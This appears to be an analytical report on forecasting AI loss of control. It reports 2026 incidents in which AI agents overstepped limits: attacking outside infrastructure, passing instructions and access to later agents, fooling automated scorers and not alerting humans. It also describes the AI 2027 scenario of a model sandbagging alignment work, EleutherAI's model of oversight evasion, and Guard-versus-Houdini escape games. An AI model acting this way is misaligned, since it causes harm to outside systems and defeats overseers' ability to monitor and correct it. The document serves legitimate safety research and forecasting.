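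OpenAI responded with several pauses. On 25 July it stopped training and running the research model behind the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a wider pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company intended to release. In late August some work was resuming under tighter monitoring, but the largest planned training run was still on hold. Pauses make incident counts harder to interpret, because a company that runs fewer agents in a given month should have fewer incidents even if the agents behave no better.

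### What an incident count needs

Calculating how often incidents happen requires a denominator, the number of occasions on which one could have happened. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, and Anthropic found them in 6 of 141,006, or one in 23,500. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, mostly because AISI deliberately gave agents internet access and a very hard task, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have reached the internet. METR's list has no denominator. It includes 21 cases from Anthropic's published model documentation and three from an OpenAI blog post, but this difference may only reflect how much each company publishes.

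Events with a common cause should count as one incident. AISI's incident could be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs or one evaluation, but the runs were not independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, but these clearly weren't 17,600 separate incidents. The most sensible unit is a cluster of all the events that come from one faulty set-up or one chain of agents influencing each other. The size of each cluster can go in a separate column.

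Severity also needs its own scale. METR grades overreach and deception separately, each in four tiers based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. For questions about control, this is a better measure of severity than cost. Bollinger and colleagues report that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt a live system to fix a routine bug, causing a 13-hour outage. The outage may well have cost more than the break-ins that Anthropic found, but it is weaker evidence that agents can escape oversight.

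The hardest correction is for changes in detection and reporting. If r is the true rate of incidents, d the share that somebody detects and q the share of those that become public, the recorded rate is

r × d × q

Suppose two incidents happen every month. If the share that is both detected and made public rises from 10% to 50%, the recorded rate goes from one every five months to one a month, even though the agents have not changed. Dating each incident by when it happened and recording how people found it both help. Developers could also search old and new logs with the same tool, so that better detection raises the counts for both periods.

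### Searching public traces

Companies decide which of their logs outsiders see, so Bollinger and colleagues proposed in June 2026 that independent groups look for incidents in public data. Investigators already use this method, called open-source intelligence, to track weapons programmes and human rights abuses. The researchers list 12 observable traces and rate each for feasibility and value. Two score high on both: transcripts that users share of AI systems defying or manipulating them, and output that goes far beyond what a task required. Unexpected connections or copies across computer networks would be just as valuable, but outsiders could rarely spot them unless regulators gave them access to private data.

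The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already collects shared transcripts and has documented hundreds of incidents. The transcripts are useful for discovering new kinds of behaviour but poor for estimating how common each kind is, because people share strange conversations much more readily than ordinary ones and nobody knows how many were never shared.

The German wiki incident accidentally tested the wider idea. The agents' edits were public from May, but researchers did not publish their findings until September. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the incident for months without disclosing it. The public edits therefore added a case to the record that the developer had left out. They did so far too late for anyone to stop the agents, but a forecaster estimating a base rate can tolerate that delay.

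### Working an update

Three clusters became public in the five weeks from 1 July to 4 August: Hugging Face, Irregular and AISI. How strongly does this favour a rate of one a month over one a year? If clusters arrive independently at a constant rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

Here k is the number of clusters and λ is the number expected. Over 35 days, λ is 1.15 if clusters occur once a month on average and 0.096 if they occur once a year. The chance of three or more is 11% at the monthly rate and 0.014% at the yearly rate, a ratio of about 800 to 1 (about 600 to 1 for exactly three). By Bayes' rule, a forecaster multiplies the prior odds of the monthly rate by this ratio. Someone who had given the monthly rate a 10% chance, with the yearly rate as the only alternative, would now give it 99%.

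That is far too confident. Anthropic searched for the Irregular cases because of OpenAI's disclosure, and some of them dated from April. They might have stayed hidden without that disclosure, so they are not an independent discovery within the five weeks. The choice of period is also suspect, because nobody would have started counting in July if the Hugging Face attack had not happened. One correction is to leave out the first cluster and start counting from its disclosure on 16 July. The table shows the effect of each correction.

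| What counts as evidence | Ratio in favour of one a month | Probability of one a month, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Three clusters in 35 days | 800 to 1 | 99% |
| Two clusters in 35 days, without Irregular | 74 to 1 | 89% |
| One further cluster in the 19 days after the first | 9 to 1 | 50% |

Even the last row assumes that detection and disclosure stayed constant, but after 21 July other organisations had good reason to look harder for incidents and to report what they found. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned at the time that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern.

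The later discoveries have the opposite effect, because they show that more incidents occurred in the spring than had been known. If we count all of OpenAI's linked incidents from May to July as one cluster and exclude Meta's, three clusters occurred between April and July. That is 0.75 a month, with a 95% interval from about two a year to two a month. The estimate is still somewhat too high, because the period begins with the earliest known case.

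The rate also measures unauthorised action against outside systems, mostly during cybersecurity tests, not loss of control. To estimate the rate of loss of control from it, a forecaster needs the chance that such an incident escalates until people can't regain control. None of the three clusters escalated that far, but with so few cases, the 95% upper bound on that chance is still 63%.

### How close was it?

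Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, gave the most alarming interpretation of the attack. In an essay that Platformer quotes, she wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The percentage is her judgement of how far the attack went towards a takeover, not the probability of one. She based it on the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their unwanted goals were and how far they went to deceive. She argued that after another jump of that size, agents might try to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company, bring newer models into it and weaken the monitoring while the company handed over more of its work.

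In her essay from late August, Cotra also forecasts that leading agents would probably be able to establish a covert, persistent rogue deployment within six months, or by the end of February 2027. Because the forecast concerns capability, it could be correct even if no such deployment happens. To test it, a company could have agents attempt such a deployment in an isolated copy of its systems while staff actively search for them.

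Others put more weight on how the companies ran their tests. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been wrongly told they were offline. OpenAI calls its attack a warning shot but attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Moody objects that the word "rogue" is an anthropomorphism that hides the practical issues. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) prefers the term "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way nobody wanted.

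Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* argues that better testing is necessary but won't be enough, because models in ordinary use also have internet access. AISI's results support that argument, since some of its agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

On either view, better containment should reduce incidents, at least for a while, so a fall in the next few months would not settle the dispute, and other observations would be more informative.

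| Observation | Expected if testing failures were the main cause | Expected if Cotra is right |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per million runs, over a year or more | They fall and stay low | They fall, then rise again with more capable models |
| Where new incidents happen | Mostly in tests with safeguards off | Also in ordinary work with safeguards on |
| Whom agents try to deceive | Automated scorers | Staff and investigators as well |
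| What agents do when their task ends | They stop | They try to keep running |

The evidence so far mostly fits the middle column. When OpenAI ran the same test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, models' tendency to attack infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold. The July agents mainly tried to fool the scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. But the known incidents come from tests partly because that is where people looked. And on 19 July, agents from a different OpenAI model regained administrator access using material the earlier agents had left behind, so an intrusion can outlast the agents that began it.

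Another useful measure would be how often agents report trouble. According to Platformer, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, and none did. OpenAI now trains its models to recognise broken tasks and then ask for clarification or stop. It could give new models impossible tasks and a chance to cheat together, then publish how many tell someone.

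## Modelling whether oversight keeps pace with AI development

A forecaster can extend each of the trends described so far separately, but the trends affect one another. More capable AI systems help people build better monitors but are harder to monitor. They also do a growing share of the work of building and checking their successors. Oversight could improve faster than past trends imply if they do this work honestly, but if some of them don't, people could lose the help they were relying on to notice the dishonesty. Whether oversight keeps pace depends on which of these processes is faster.

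Several recent models describe such a race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the danger rises with capability and falls as safety research accumulates, so pausing capability research helps as long as safety research continues. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), alignment declines in proportion to the gap between what AI agents can optimise and what people can verify, and using AI to check AI speeds up the decline. EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a more detailed model in 2026, built mainly by David Johnston. It makes the more optimistic assumption that cooperative AI systems are as good at building monitors as they are at building AI.

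### The EleutherAI model

The model divides the AI labour used to build new AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Work is uncooperative if a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and if it tends to make future systems behave the same way. For example, an agent might fake a safety test, and the faked result might end up in the next system's training data. The model classifies labour by task, so if an AI system behaves like this in 5% of its tasks, 5% of its labour is uncooperative.

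Uncooperative work has two sources. One is leakage, EleutherAI's term for uncooperative work that people and cooperative AI systems produce by accident, for instance by rewarding the wrong thing in training. The other is self-propagation, in which uncooperative systems pass on their own tendencies. Developers and cooperative systems respond by documenting misbehaviour (detection) and then correcting or blocking it (repair). Evasion counteracts detection and repair. It grows when uncooperative systems find ways around the monitors, but also without any such effort, because larger and more autonomous systems are harder to check.

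EleutherAI does not forecast how fast automation will proceed. Instead of months, its clock counts growth in total AI labour, A:

σ = ln(A/A₀)

One unit of σ is the time AI labour takes to grow 2.72-fold, which is about seven months if AI labour doubles every five months. In the equations below, a prime (′) means the change per unit of σ.

Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, c = 1 − u the cooperative share, and h the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. Uncooperative production before repair is leakage plus self-propagation:

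G = k(c + h) + ru

Here k is the leakage rate, which the central version of the model sets equal for people and AI. The factor r is how well uncooperative work propagates itself compared with cooperative work. Repair catches a fraction R of this production. Total production is

F = c + h + ru − δRG

where δ is the part of the caught work that repair destroys, as when a filter blocks an output. Retraining turns the rest into cooperative work. The uncooperative share then moves towards its share of new production, at a speed γ that reflects how quickly new systems replace old ones:

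u′ = γ((1 − R)G/F − u)

Human labour stays constant while AI labour grows, so h′ = −h. The repaired fraction R depends on three stocks, each measured relative to total AI labour. They are misbehaviour that monitors have documented but nobody has fixed (b), misbehaviour that developers have fixed (s), and everything that monitoring does not yet cover (e):

b′ = m(c + h/a)/F − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

e′ = n + vmu/F − e

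R = s/(b + s + e)

In these equations, m is the productivity of monitoring work, a is how good AI is at that work relative to people, and ρ is the speed of repair. The rate at which new blind spots appear as automation expands is n, and v is how much more effective uncooperative labour is at evasion than cooperative labour is at monitoring. The final term in each of the first three equations represents dilution, because old coverage applies to a smaller share of a growing workforce. The fraction monitors see is (b + s)/(b + s + e), which is larger than the fraction developers have fixed.

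EleutherAI took most of its starting values from AI companies' reports. OpenAI's monitors had flagged deception in 1.6% to 4.8% of production traffic, depending on the model, and Google DeepMind had found sabotage in 2% to 3% of simulated tasks. EleutherAI used an observed rate of 2.5% and guessed that monitors detect half of all misbehaviour, which implies a true rate of 5%. It also estimated that AI speeds up AI development by about 20%, so human labour is five times AI labour.

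### One step of the share equation

The calibrated values are u = 0.05, h = 5, k = 0.062, r = 1, δ = 0.7, γ = 1.75 and R = 0.28. Putting them into the equations gives

G = 0.062 × (0.95 + 5) + 0.05 = 0.4189

(1 − R)G = 0.72 × 0.4189 = 0.3016

F = 0.95 + 5 + 0.05 − 0.7 × 0.28 × 0.4189 = 5.9179

u′ = 1.75 × (0.3016/5.9179 − 0.05) = 0.0017

At this rate, the uncooperative share rises by less than 0.2 percentage points while AI labour grows 2.72-fold. This near-balance is an assumption, because EleutherAI chose the leakage rate to keep today's level of misbehaviour roughly steady. The balance does not last as AI takes over the work. The table repeats the calculation with less human labour and everything else unchanged.

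| AI labour relative to human labour | Part of uncooperative production due to self-propagation | Rise in the uncooperative share per unit of σ |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth (starting point) | 12% | 0.2 points |
| Equal | 29% | 2.2 points |
| Ten times | 43% | 4.7 points |

Some human labour also produces uncooperative AI, but most of it produces cooperative AI, which dilutes whatever the uncooperative systems pass on. Without that dilution, self-propagation matters more.

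### Where the central path leads

When EleutherAI ran the model with no change in policy, the uncooperative share levelled off at about 25%. It crossed 10%, which EleutherAI somewhat arbitrarily calls high risk, when AI labour was about ten times human labour. AI labour reaches that level 3.3 doublings after it equals human labour, a point EleutherAI calls parity. If AI labour doubles every five months, the share crosses 10% about 17 months after parity. EleutherAI considers doubling times of three to seven months plausible, which gives a range of 10 to 23 months.

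EleutherAI also ran the model with many randomly drawn combinations of values. In 35% of these runs, the uncooperative share ended below 10%. Among runs that ended above 20%, the median run crossed 20% about 1.4 years after parity, and the fastest quarter crossed it within about five months of parity. Neither parity itself nor any single decision to hand work over to AI made a difference to the curves.

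On the central path, halving the leakage rate or roughly tripling monitoring would keep the share below 10%. Repair would have to become about six times faster to have the same effect. Even extremely fast repair could not bring the share below about 8%, because developers can only fix misbehaviour they have found. Reducing only the leakage from human work would not change the long-run result, because human labour eventually becomes a negligible part of the total.

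In the model, if uncooperative work propagates itself just 3% to 4% better than cooperative work, the uncooperative share no longer settles and eventually approaches 100%, which EleutherAI calls takeover. For example, when the share is 40% and human labour no longer matters, uncooperative systems supply 39.2% of new labour if both kinds of work propagate equally well (r = 1), so the share slowly falls. With r = 1.04, they supply 40.1%, so the share keeps rising. Such a small advantage is enough because a larger uncooperative share also means more evasion and less monitoring, which weakens repair as more work needs repairing.

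### Why these are weak predictions

Johnston does not put much weight on these results as predictions, mainly because nobody has good estimates of leakage and self-propagation. Almost no misbehaviour today propagates itself, but EleutherAI treated all of it as self-propagating in case that changes. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself, the uncooperative share ends up at around 1.5%.

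The 35% figure has the same weakness. EleutherAI drew r evenly from the range 0.85 to 1.35, and 62% of that range lies above 1.04, where the central version ends in takeover. The share of good outcomes therefore reflects the choice of range as much as any evidence. EleutherAI also held r constant within each random run. When it let self-propagation and leakage fluctuate, as they would if uncooperative systems occasionally found a new way to spread, the share of good outcomes fell to between 20% and 29%.

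The starting point may also be out of date. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites an estimate that AI makes research labour at AI companies 1.7 times as productive, and METR's later findings at Anthropic also suggest a speed-up well above 20%. If 1.7 is right, parity was less than three months away when the group published its update. But the long-run result would be milder, because EleutherAI inferred leakage from today's misbehaviour. If more of that misbehaviour already comes from self-propagation, less leakage is needed to explain it. EleutherAI's calibration formula then gives a leakage rate of 0.049, and the share settles at about 17%.

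Another questionable feature of the model is that the speed of AI progress does not affect the path. If every process runs twice as fast, the shares go through the same values in half the time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues instead that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. Speed is irrelevant only if repair speeds up along with everything else, which requires that people are not the bottleneck in fixing things. EleutherAI estimated from five of Anthropic's model cards, the reports that accompany new models, that a known kind of misbehaviour halves in about four months. If AI labour began doubling every 2.5 months and misbehaviour still took four months to halve, ρ would fall by half, and the central path would end in takeover.

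A forecaster also cannot infer the probability of loss of control from the uncooperative share, because a quarter of AI labour could be uncooperative without any system being able to resist shutdown. EleutherAI warns that the model becomes unreliable once the uncooperative share is large, since uncooperative systems might then attack cooperative ones, or companies might divert resources from building AI to suppressing misbehaviour.

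### Measurements that would help

The most useful measurement would come from repeatedly testing old models with new audits. Suppose an audit in 2026 finds misbehaviour in 2.5% of a model's tasks, and later audits of the same model and tasks find 3.8%, 4.6% and 4.9%. The figures are approaching 5%, so the 2026 audit probably caught about half. Such an estimate would replace the guess about what monitors miss, and a series of them would help to determine leakage and self-propagation. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter companion to the model, therefore recommends archiving model weights, audit tools and records of the work developers used each model for.

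Self-propagation also needs direct study. Epidemiologists estimate how many further infections each case causes, and EleutherAI would like a similar number for each way that misbehaviour can spread, such as through training data or through models copying themselves. This number is hard to estimate because it depends on the best strategy uncooperative systems can find in real conditions, and a test may not reproduce those conditions. OpenAI's agents spread unauthorised behaviour through messages in the summer of 2026, but most of the evidence concerns agents influencing each other while they worked, not training their successors.

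The model implies that if monitoring improves while an old AI system stays the same, new audits should find more misbehaviour in it. Results in Anthropic's model cards are consistent with this. Anthropic rescores older systems with newer versions of Petri, an automated audit, and the scores for the same system tend to rise.

This is weak support, because almost any model in which audits improve implies the same thing. An audit that raises more false alarms would also produce higher scores, and Anthropic changed the AI that judges the results with every card. The check provides no evidence on whether misbehaviour propagates itself or where the uncooperative share will settle. A more demanding test will be whether observed misbehaviour bends upwards as AI takes over more development, as EleutherAI expects if safety effort stays the same.

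### Gradual failure or a sudden break

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a more abrupt failure. An AI system called Agent-3 is dishonest about things its training cannot verify, but tries to align its successor with its developer's rules. The successor, Agent-4, appears in September 2027, deliberately works against the developer, and plans to align the next system to itself. The AI Futures Project estimates that real progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, a system like Agent-4 would arrive between about the end of 2027 and the autumn of 2028, although progress in capability does not show whether the alignment failure would follow.

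To model this break, EleutherAI raised leakage from AI labour to 0.9, so that nine-tenths of the effort to reproduce cooperative AI ends up producing uncooperative AI. The uncooperative share then rises to almost 100% by the time AI labour is 100 times human labour. Monitoring and repair would both have to improve 30-fold to hold it just above 10%. EleutherAI says that a leakage rate of 0.8 or 0.99 would fit the story equally well and give very different results.

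A sudden break should be visible because the model treats evasion as something that accumulates over time. Until newly uncooperative systems have built it up, even monitors that catch only 10% of misbehaviour would record a sharp rise. A gradual failure might never produce such a rise. In another of EleutherAI's runs, the uncooperative share reached the same level smoothly and left no obvious sign in the observed rate, although monitoring had to start out catching only 7% of misbehaviour.

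The hump depends on new systems having to learn evasion after they start work. Agent-4 recognises tests from the start because they are shorter and simpler than its daily tasks, and real models already show evaluation awareness before release. If systems develop evasion at the same time as the harmful propensity, the warning could be much smaller.

People would also have to act on it. In *AI 2027*, researchers notice that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add noise to it, as if it had been holding back, and probes of its internal activity raise alarms. But the company's leaders hesitate because the probes are known to give false alarms and a Chinese rival is two months behind.

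### Oversight as a game between unequal players

EleutherAI assumed that uncooperative labour is twice as effective at evasion as cooperative labour is at monitoring, but found no strong reason to rule out a factor of ten. An experiment could narrow down this ratio by having AI models compete. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models compete in four games, in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to get past it.

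They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in 11. Each model has separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini. Engels and colleagues plotted these ratings against the model's general ability, measured by its score on the public ranking Chatbot Arena. They expected each curve to be flat while a model is too weak to play properly, then rise in a straight line, and flatten again once better play is impossible. The slope of the rising part shows how much a gain in general ability improves play.

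The success rates in the table are for a Houdini whose general rating is 400 points above that of the most capable trusted Guard.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group | Helps Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
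| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | Helps Houdinis more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a role-play | Helps Guards, hardly affects Houdinis | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate is barely above 50%. Wargames has the lowest rate. Greater ability mostly helps the Guard in that game, but this is not enough if the Guard starts too far behind.

The rates assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the success rates of the steps are multiplied together, and extra steps help only when the task already favours the overseer. If the slopes are equal and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, oversight across a 400-point gap in general ability succeeds 50% of the time with one step, 58% with two smaller steps and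 56% with three. Without that advantage, it succeeds 9% of the time with one step and only 6% with two.

The results are old, since Engels and colleagues ran most of the games between February and April 2025. They also involve a good deal of extrapolation, because the models spanned only 274 rating points, less than the 400-point gap. The Houdinis misbehaved because they were prompted to. In the coding game, more capable Houdinis did better only because they more often produced a flaw that worked, and those flaws were no harder to spot.

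Other evidence suggests that factors besides a gap in ability also matter. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine language models acting as monitors scored 30 to 49 percentage points below the best possible result. Their scores had no detectable link to their capability, although nine models are enough to reveal only a large effect. A 20-line program reached the maximum, and the same models scored almost 100% once they were told what to compare. Some failures of oversight may therefore come from poor instructions and be easy to fix.

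For dated forecasts, Engels and colleagues propose a "control half-life", the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half. If a new system needs overseeing every τ months, and each time there is a chance p of losing control permanently, the half-life is

t = τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

If a new system arrives every six months and each has a 10% chance of causing a failure, the half-life is about 3.3 years. This is the earlier hazard calculation with a constant hazard. But oversight in these games usually became less successful as the gap in ability between system and overseer grew, so if systems improve faster than their overseers, the hazard would rise and the half-life would be shorter. The game results are also evidence against the single, constant evasion advantage in EleutherAI's model, since the balance between the two sides differed by task and changed with ability.

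### Use as an early warning

Johnston sees more promise in using a better version of the model as part of an early-warning system. The system would divide possible states of AI development into three zones. In the green zone, nearly all AI labour is cooperative and measurements are reliable. The orange zone is a buffer where the risk is still low, but developers need to act to get back to green. In the red zone, measurements are failing or the risk is too high.

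The system is meant to detect drift out of the green zone. It would not necessarily recognise the red zone, because by then uncooperative systems might be able to corrupt the measurements. Developers would also need separate evidence that they were starting in the green zone. These limits make the proposal more credible, since overseers with most of the labour on their side have a much easier job than overseers facing an equal opponent. However, they also mean that a good reading should not reassure anyone who doubts that most AI labour is cooperative today.

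EleutherAI tested a simple alarm on its random runs, 35% of which ended well. The alarm compares observed misbehaviour with today's rate of 2.5%. Of the runs at or below that rate at parity, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of those above it. Once AI labour reached five times human labour, the figures were 79% and 22%. A good reading multiplies the odds of a good outcome by 2.8 at parity and by seven at the later point. The later reading is more informative, but at five months per doubling it comes almost a year after parity, which leaves less time to respond. A good reading also proves little on its own, because every run that ended well had a counterpart that ended badly and whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of its own.

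The signal would also be faint. On the central path, observed misbehaviour rises from 2.5% to only about 4.5% by the time the true share reaches 10%. A change in the audits or in the mix of tasks could easily produce or hide a difference of that size. Retrospective audits would give a clearer picture, but if the results arrive a year late and AI labour doubles every five months, they describe a workforce less than a fifth of the current size. EleutherAI suggests using older, better-understood systems for AI development, which would shorten the relevant lag but slow development somewhat.

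The hardest case for any such system is an AI that almost always behaves well but waits for a rare chance to gain power undetected. Agent-4 does something similar by holding back only on the small part of alignment research that might expose it. Because the model counts tasks, an AI like this would hardly affect the uncooperative share, even if its few bad actions decided the outcome.

Johnston answers that while cooperative labour dominates, such systems could sabotage perhaps one piece of research in 50, which would not reliably stop others from making the same discovery. If they were spreading, the much larger cooperative side would probably find the method first, or later audits of old models would keep finding new misbehaviour for longer than expected. He does not claim that this argument is conclusive. It is most convincing for sabotage of research, which others can repeat, and much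 less convincing for theft of model weights, which needs to succeed only once.

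## Deciding whether another technology's record applies to AI

EleutherAI had to guess several values in its model because AI agents have existed for only a few years. Investigators have counted plane crashes, reactor accidents and laboratory infections for decades, and a forecaster could use their findings to fill gaps in a forecast about AI. Whether this makes sense depends on what the forecaster wants to take from those records.

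A number from another technology's record, such as its rate of accidents per year of operation, is the hardest thing to apply to AI, because everything that determined it must be roughly the same for AI. A trend can still apply when more of those conditions differ. If accidents in another industry became rarer as it gained experience, AI incidents might decline too, even from a different starting level and at a different speed.

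The mechanism behind a safeguard's failure can apply to AI even if only one part of the two situations matches. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which won't have happened yet when a prediction would be useful. A forecaster can't use the two-thirds figure to estimate how often monitors will miss a misbehaving agent. But the mechanism applies to models that recognise tests, because they also respond to a clue that is present in the test and absent in real use.

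Lessons about organisations require the least similarity between technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor say companies competed by neglecting safety in the steamboat, mining, meatpacking and garment industries, and argue that such races end once regulation makes companies bear the costs. AI companies could face the same temptation even though their technology is very different.

### The outside view

The case for starting from past records comes from psychology. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on decision-making. After about a year, he asked the members to write down how long a finished draft would take, and they answered between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and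 the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took another eight years to finish the book.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the team's method the inside view, because it relied on the details of the case and the plan. The outside view starts with what happened in similar cases and leaves those details for later. Fox had known about the other teams, but his first guess was as optimistic as everyone else's. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo describe this as a general tendency to treat problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Planners have since turned the outside view into a routine method called "reference class forecasting". According to *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, after a study of inaccurate demand forecasts for public works.

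Kahneman considers the close match in his own case a fluke. He recommends starting from the outside view and then adjusting, and only if the forecaster chooses the reference class well. The other teams were a good choice because the kinds of trouble that delayed his team, such as illness, divorce and slow bureaucracies, must have delayed them too.

### One event, many classes

Choosing the class is difficult because every event belongs to many classes. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects most ways of understanding probability, including those that don't define it as a frequency. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, for example, a forecaster could have classed its exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency,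 each of which has its own base rate.

Estimates for AI can differ enormously depending on the reference class. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for estimating the chance that AI with superhuman general abilities would cause human extinction. The table gives weighted averages for several of them over 50 years.

| Reference class | What it measures | Average |
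|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | Share of other species that die out as a result | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| Existing AI systems | Chance that one kills eight billion people | 0.07% |
| Other suggested threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

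The top figure is more than 1,200 times the bottom one. Different ways of combining the classes gave probabilities of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. None of these figures is a probability of loss of control, which could happen without killing everyone.

Even within a single class, a lot depends on how the forecaster counts. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the figure for earlier inventions rests heavily on a prior, the probability assumed before looking at any cases. With the prior that Freitas-Groff used, n harmless inventions leave an estimated risk of

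0.5 / (n + 1)

for the next one. The lowest estimate in this class, 0.61%, corresponds to 81 inventions, and the highest, 6.33%, to about seven. Whether the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb count as one invention or two therefore affects the answer. The absence of extinctions is also weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody would be left to record one.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. People on both sides of the AI debate also suspect that the other side's hopes or fears shape its choices. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that people already worried about AI are more likely to take up forecasting its risks. *AI is not normal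 technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. A partial remedy is to write down the classes and their weights before looking up any rates, and to let someone who expects a different answer choose half of the classes.

### How to test a comparison

Narayanan and Kapoor also offer a principle for choosing. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecast is only as accurate as the process behind the past events is similar to the process behind the future one. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss. Estimates of car accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. A forecaster can turn this principle into a procedure:

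1. Name the quantity to borrow. "Lessons from aviation" is too vague to check, but "fatal accidents per million flights" can be checked.
2. State what caused that quantity to have the value it had.
3. Ask whether the same cause operates for AI, given differences in capability, scale and failure modes.
4. Ask whether the source was changing as fast as AI is.

Capability matters because some hazards can plan and adapt. A pipe inspector can rely on a crack staying where it is. A safety record that depends on the hazard staying put is weak evidence about an agent that can read the inspection schedule and plan around it.

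For scale, the forecaster should consider the number of copies, their speed and the flaws they share. Suppose a bank requires two signatures on each payment, and each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of approving a fraudulent one. Two employees who err independently will both approve it one time in a million. Two copies of an AI model with the same error rate will both approve it one time in 1,000 if they always make the same mistakes. The two-signature rule's record with employees would then overstate the protection it gives with AI copies, even though the individual error rates are the same.

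Types of failure differ in whether people can see them, whether one failure makes others more likely, and whether people can recover. When an airliner crashes, everyone knows, investigators can look for the cause, and most other aircraft are unaffected. If a group of AI agents stayed hidden, people might not know there was anything to investigate, and the group could pass on its methods in the meantime.

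An airliner can stay in service for decades without changing much, so ten years of flight records cover roughly the same machine. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year. An incident rate averaged over the past year therefore combines very different systems, and it may not apply to any system operating next year.

If a comparison passes only in part, a forecaster can weight it. Let w be the probability that the cause carries over, s the rate in the source and q the rate the forecaster would otherwise expect. The combined estimate is

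ws + (1 − w)q

With w at 30%, s at 1% a year and q at 10%, this gives 7.3%. Halving s to 0.5% lowers the result only to 7.15%, while doubling w to 60% lowers it to 4.6%. When a comparison is doubtful, measuring the other technology's record more precisely does little to improve the forecast, so time is better spent finding out whether the cause applies.

### Pathogens and AI agents

Researchers often compare advanced AI with dangerous pathogens, and the comparison has inspired policies. Both could escape from the place where people study them and do harm far away. A forecaster might want to use the rate at which pathogens escape laboratories to predict how often AI agents will break out of a company's tests.

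That rate depends on how often people make mistakes and how well they follow safety rules. Scientists who work with pathogens have a strong personal reason to follow the rules, since they could be among the first to fall ill. An engineer who connects a test environment to the internet by mistake faces no such danger, so the cause of the rate differs between the two fields even before the forecaster considers AI itself.

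The difference in capability is larger still. Pathogens evolve, but they can't study a laboratory's procedures or leave instructions for one another, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026. On scale, pathogens also copy themselves, but they attack human bodies, which have evolved defences over a very long time and which medicine understands increasingly well. AI systems could also attack computer networks, infrastructure and political institutions, few of which were designed to withstand them. Software can also reach another continent in seconds, without needing contact between hosts.

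An outbreak is usually noticeable because people become ill, and doctors must report many diseases to a known authority. AI agents trying to stay hidden may give no visible sign of their presence. Only recovery can be easier with AI than with an outbreak, because a company can switch off agents on its own servers. This advantage disappears once copies are running elsewhere.

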